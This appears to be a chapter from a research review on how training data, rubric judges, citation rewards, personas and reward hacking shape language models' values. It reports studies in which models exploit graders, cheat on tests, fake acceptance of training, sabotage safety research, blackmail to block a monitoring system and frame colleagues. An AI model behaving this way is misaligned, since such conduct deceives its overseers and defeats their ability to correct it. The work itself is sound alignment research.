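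The other reply to the argument is that reflection can revise values. A corpus might contain both the principle that cruelty is wrong whoever suffers it and the opinion that masters may beat their servants. A model that put the two together could conclude that beating servants is wrong, even if no author had done so. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for adjusting principles and particular verdicts until they fit together, and people have probably changed their values this way many times.

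This resembles inferring a round Earth from the flat-earth society's star tables. But a model could also remove the contradiction by deciding that servants don't count. Betz and Richardson's models became more coherent by training on their own conclusions, and that coherence would be just as compatible with either resolution. In astronomy, a further observation could show which one is right, but people don't agree on what would count as an observation in ethics. Reflection that works by removing contradictions also wouldn't correct a cruel set of values that is already consistent.

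Cooperation and reflection can therefore lead a model to values that no author held. Neither gives it a way to check them.

### Grading against a written rubric

Developers still have to train models to write essays, give advice and plan research. A common method is to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a language model grade each answer against it. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies this method to feedback on students' essays. It points out that a list of yes-or-no items can cover several aspects of the feedback's quality, which no single pass-or-fail rule can capture.

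Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, and the judge returns a score *s* of 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the reward as

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

Suppose somebody asks a model about chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6 of 8 points, for a reward of 0.75. GRPO can then compare this reward with those of other attempts, as it does with test results.

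*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces rubric-based training to Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that guided training with one fixed set of written principles. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers now use rubrics for creative writing and long documents, and alongside verifiers. In one study it describes, combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

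Human-written text influences this reward through both the criteria and the judge. A language model often writes the criteria, and a language model also applies them, relying on what it learned from human writing about what counts as plain language or a moving ending. If critics in the training corpus overrate ornate prose, the judge probably will too, and training will make the model write ornately. Grading an essay involves opinion, unlike running a test. The problem is smaller for criteria that are nearly factual, such as whether an answer mentions an ambulance, than for criteria such as whether it is kind.

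A judge trained on the corpus can still help a model write better. Many people can recognise a good story they couldn't have written, and models seem able to as well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this ability to reward a model according to comparisons between pairs of answers, within a planned sequence of training. It uses no human preference data or stronger teacher model. The trained model won 73.9% of the time on FictionBench, a test of creative writing, and people preferred its writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, it improved on the starting model by 14.6% and did better than models trained in other ways, including one with a separate rubric for each question.

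The human preference is the most informative of these results, because the training didn't use people's ratings. It suggests that the model could already judge fairly well what readers like, and that training led it to write accordingly. The model must have learned what readers like largely from text. The experiment can't show whether the model would recognise good writing of a kind that readers have always undervalued, because the people who judged the result were readers too.

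Judges also make mistakes that training can exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "Vacuous Credit", in which the judge gives a high score on a criterion to an answer that lacks the required information. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models learned to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their answers fell. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which grades research plans, instructs the writer of a plan not to praise it, presumably because the praise might raise the judge's score.

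*Rubric Dropout* measures such overrating with a second judge, a stronger model from a different family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the same answers, and the researchers count the criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet. They acknowledge that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". If the training judge wrongly marks 20 criteria in 100 as met and the stronger judge makes 15 of the same mistakes, the count will include only the other 5. Models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share mistakes. The paper's remedy is to drop some criteria at random at every step, which makes a rubric harder to exploit but does not change how the judge assesses quality.

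### Learning research taste from citations

Later events, such as citations, can replace a judge's taste as a training signal. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers would be cited more. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had been cited significantly more than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one paper. It received a reward of 1 if it chose the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

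The researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
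| Peer reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first of these tests, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. Part of the improvement, at least in weaker models, probably came from giving the same verdict when the two papers were swapped. One model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 5.3% before training, far below chance. But the models must also have become better at judging the papers. A version of the 30-billion-parameter model trained only on computer science also improved at physics and mathematics, and the gains remained when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher or on closely matched topics.

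The citations gave the models information that wasn't in their corpus. Accuracy rose even on papers published after the developers had released the starting models, whose corpus couldn't have included anything about how those papers were received. In this respect, the method resembles training on forecasts.

It also resembles forecasting because predicting citations is a factual judgement about what researchers will do. The prediction becomes an evaluative judgement only if citations measure merit. Tong and colleagues defend that premise with Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and with Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense of how others might judge. Citations are a rough version of such a verdict, but researchers also cite papers because a topic is fashionable or a tool is handy. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential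 papers attract few citations at first. A model that perfectly predicted the next few years' citations would undervalue those papers, as everyone else would.

They then used a small trained judge to teach other models to propose research ideas. Each model wrote several ideas for following up a paper, the judge compared every pair, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models voted on which ideas had more potential, and they preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge was a model that had never trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from taste that the judge had without that training. Nobody has carried out the proposed research, so the evidence that the ideas are better is the opinion of language models.

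### Which stage of training sets a model's opinions

Research taste is a fairly narrow kind of evaluation. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) studied how models acquire opinions on public questions such as abortion, immigration and climate change. The researchers chose 550 questions on 11 topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At many points during post-training, a model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

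Researchers fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3, each on one of two sets of example answers, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach values.

These datasets still changed the values that models expressed. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and that share neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The training examples differed in the same way. Among those that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

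Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on human or AI preferences between answers, using three algorithms and two popular datasets. They report that this changed the models' opinions little. That is true of most of their results, but on climate change one algorithm raised the supporting share by 20 points and another by 27, more than Alpaca did for immigration.

Preferences usually had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same position and differed in tone or length. To test this, the researchers created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When training favoured support for immigration, the algorithm DPO raised the share of supporting answers by 53 points. PPO, an older algorithm that penalises moving away from the fine-tuned model, hardly changed it. Training on preferences can therefore change a model's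 opinions, but the popular datasets contain few pairs of opposing answers.

Bhatia and colleagues left out the two stages that matter most here. They deliberately set aside what the base models had learned from the corpus, and they didn't test RLVR. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

Google DeepMind researchers have since taken versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned from the corpus and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual example answers. They compared these with the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two groups behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, on requests they should refuse, and on a programming task that measured how often they cheated. This surprised the researchers, who warn that other model families may differ. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of the example answers from that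 of the corpus. If earlier models wrote some of the examples, those models' reinforcement learning could also have had an indirect effect.

### Characters learned from text

A few thousand examples about everyday tasks might shape a model's opinions on immigration if training teaches it what sort of character it is playing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many personas as it learns to predict text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems from stories. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

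Suppose a model starts 90% confident that the Assistant is careful and well meaning, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. An example then shows the Assistant adding a security flaw that nobody requested. If a careful character would do this 0.1% of the time, a careless one 2% and a malicious one 50%, then by Bayes' rule the probabilities become 12% for careful, 23% for careless and 65% for malicious. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps as teaching material, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would hardly change.

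Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour more widely, and sometimes doesn't. Models trained to write insecure code without disclosing it also expressed a wish to harm people, a phenomenon known as *emergent misalignment*. The wider misconduct didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

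Evidence from inside the networks supports this. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that grew stronger with emergent misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or suppressing it changed how badly the model behaved. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which Tice and colleagues altered the training corpus. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones improved its behaviour. This is direct evidence that the assistant's behaviour depends counterfactually on the corpus, and it concerns the stage that Bhatia and colleagues left out.

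One objection is that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most insecure code comes from programmers who are merely careless. If careless characters added such flaws 20% of the time instead of 2%, the same calculation would make carelessness 75% likely and malice 21%, and the theory would predict a sloppy assistant. Defenders can plausibly reply that the flaws in the training examples look deliberate, but the theory would be more convincing if researchers estimated these probabilities from the corpus before running the experiment. The results with bird names are harder to dismiss, since few modern writers use such names.

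Marks and colleagues don't claim that post-training only selects a character. They consider the strict comparison with Bayes' rule somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the Assistant's preferences somehow affected text written as the user. The prompt described a coin toss that would decide whether the model had to do a task it liked or one it disliked. The model then completed the *user's* announcement of how the coin had landed. In one case it gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the task it preferred and 1% to the other. The base model typically gave the two sides equal chances.

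### Goals that belong to no character

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. Critics illustrate this second view with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask.

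Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between these two. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation. The model might learn to switch personas until the user stays. None of the personas would want to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as though it did.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona to explain most behaviour. Post-training may mainly bring out what a model has already learned, and reusing a character is simpler than developing new goals. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal without any characters to imitate. Their impression was that the theory predicted behaviour as well after developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025 as it had before, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

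Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects heavy reinforcement learning to transform the Assistant. In the scenario, a model first acquires the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and training on long tasks gradually distorts it. Its idea of honesty expands to allow convenient falsehoods. Aims such as acquiring information or impressing people start out as ways to be helpful and become ends in themselves. Further, more intense training makes the original identity unrecognisable. Kokotajlo still calls the result the Assistant, but he thinks the distinction between the model and its character breaks down during training. The final goals would reflect whatever training had rewarded, and might be goals that no character in the corpus ever had.

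The scenario is a forecast, not evidence that this happens. If it did, a model would have values that came from neither the corpus nor anyone's intentions. Step three of the argument would then be false, but that would not make the model's values any better.

### When a program check teaches misconduct

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward by fooling the check without doing the task. It is a good test of these ideas because the reward comes from a program that returns a pass or a fail and has nothing to do with morality. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study, published in November 2025, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose checks could be fooled. The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways that the checks had never rewarded. They pretended to accept their training, sabotaged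 safety research and cooperated with malicious users. When the prompt during training described the cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They measured misconduct with an automated auditor and two invented workplaces. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to increase its influence. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat and stayed flat in runs where it never learned to. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, models that cheated showed about as much misconduct as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

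The check could not have taught the model to blackmail anyone, since passing it gives at most one bit of information, and that bit was about a program. The model must have learned to connect cheating on a test with blackmail from something else, and Jose and Stastny think this was presumably its training text. People who cheat in stories and news reports often do other bad things. Saying that cheating is allowed changes what cheating implies about the character, just as a request for insecure code changes what writing it implies.

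Another possible explanation for the effect of the permission is that the model learned to misbehave only when the prompt contains it, in which case tests without it would miss the misconduct. A second experiment by Jose and Stastny avoids this problem by leaving the prompts unchanged. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing models that cheat as favouring consequentialist ethics, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. They trained the model on these documents and then rewarded it for cheating. It became much more likely to give consequentialist reasons when answering moral questions. Neither the documents nor the training in cheating had much effect alone, so the values the model learned from the reward depended on the text it was trained on first.

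Training on text didn't always have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored higher on a combined measure of misconduct (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that hadn't been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and wrongdoing by discussing the two together. They may also have been too few to replace what the model had already learned, since they contained about 200 million tokens and a pretraining corpus contains hundreds of billions or trillions.

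All of this comes from one model and one set of tasks, and another attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results was less clear. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe that attempt in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny report that the study found no measurable benefit from describing cheating as permitted. But Golechha and colleagues saw little misconduct on any test except the one about framing a colleague, and their error bars were fairly wide. A treatment can't reduce misconduct much when there is little to begin with, so this is weak evidence against the effect.

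The failed documents also raise a doubt about how researchers measure values. The model trained on them gave approving answers when asked directly about cheating, in many forms and under pressure, but those answers poorly predicted what it would learn from being rewarded for cheating. *Value Drifts* also measured opinions by asking models for them, so it may have recorded what models say about immigration without finding the associations that later training would draw on.
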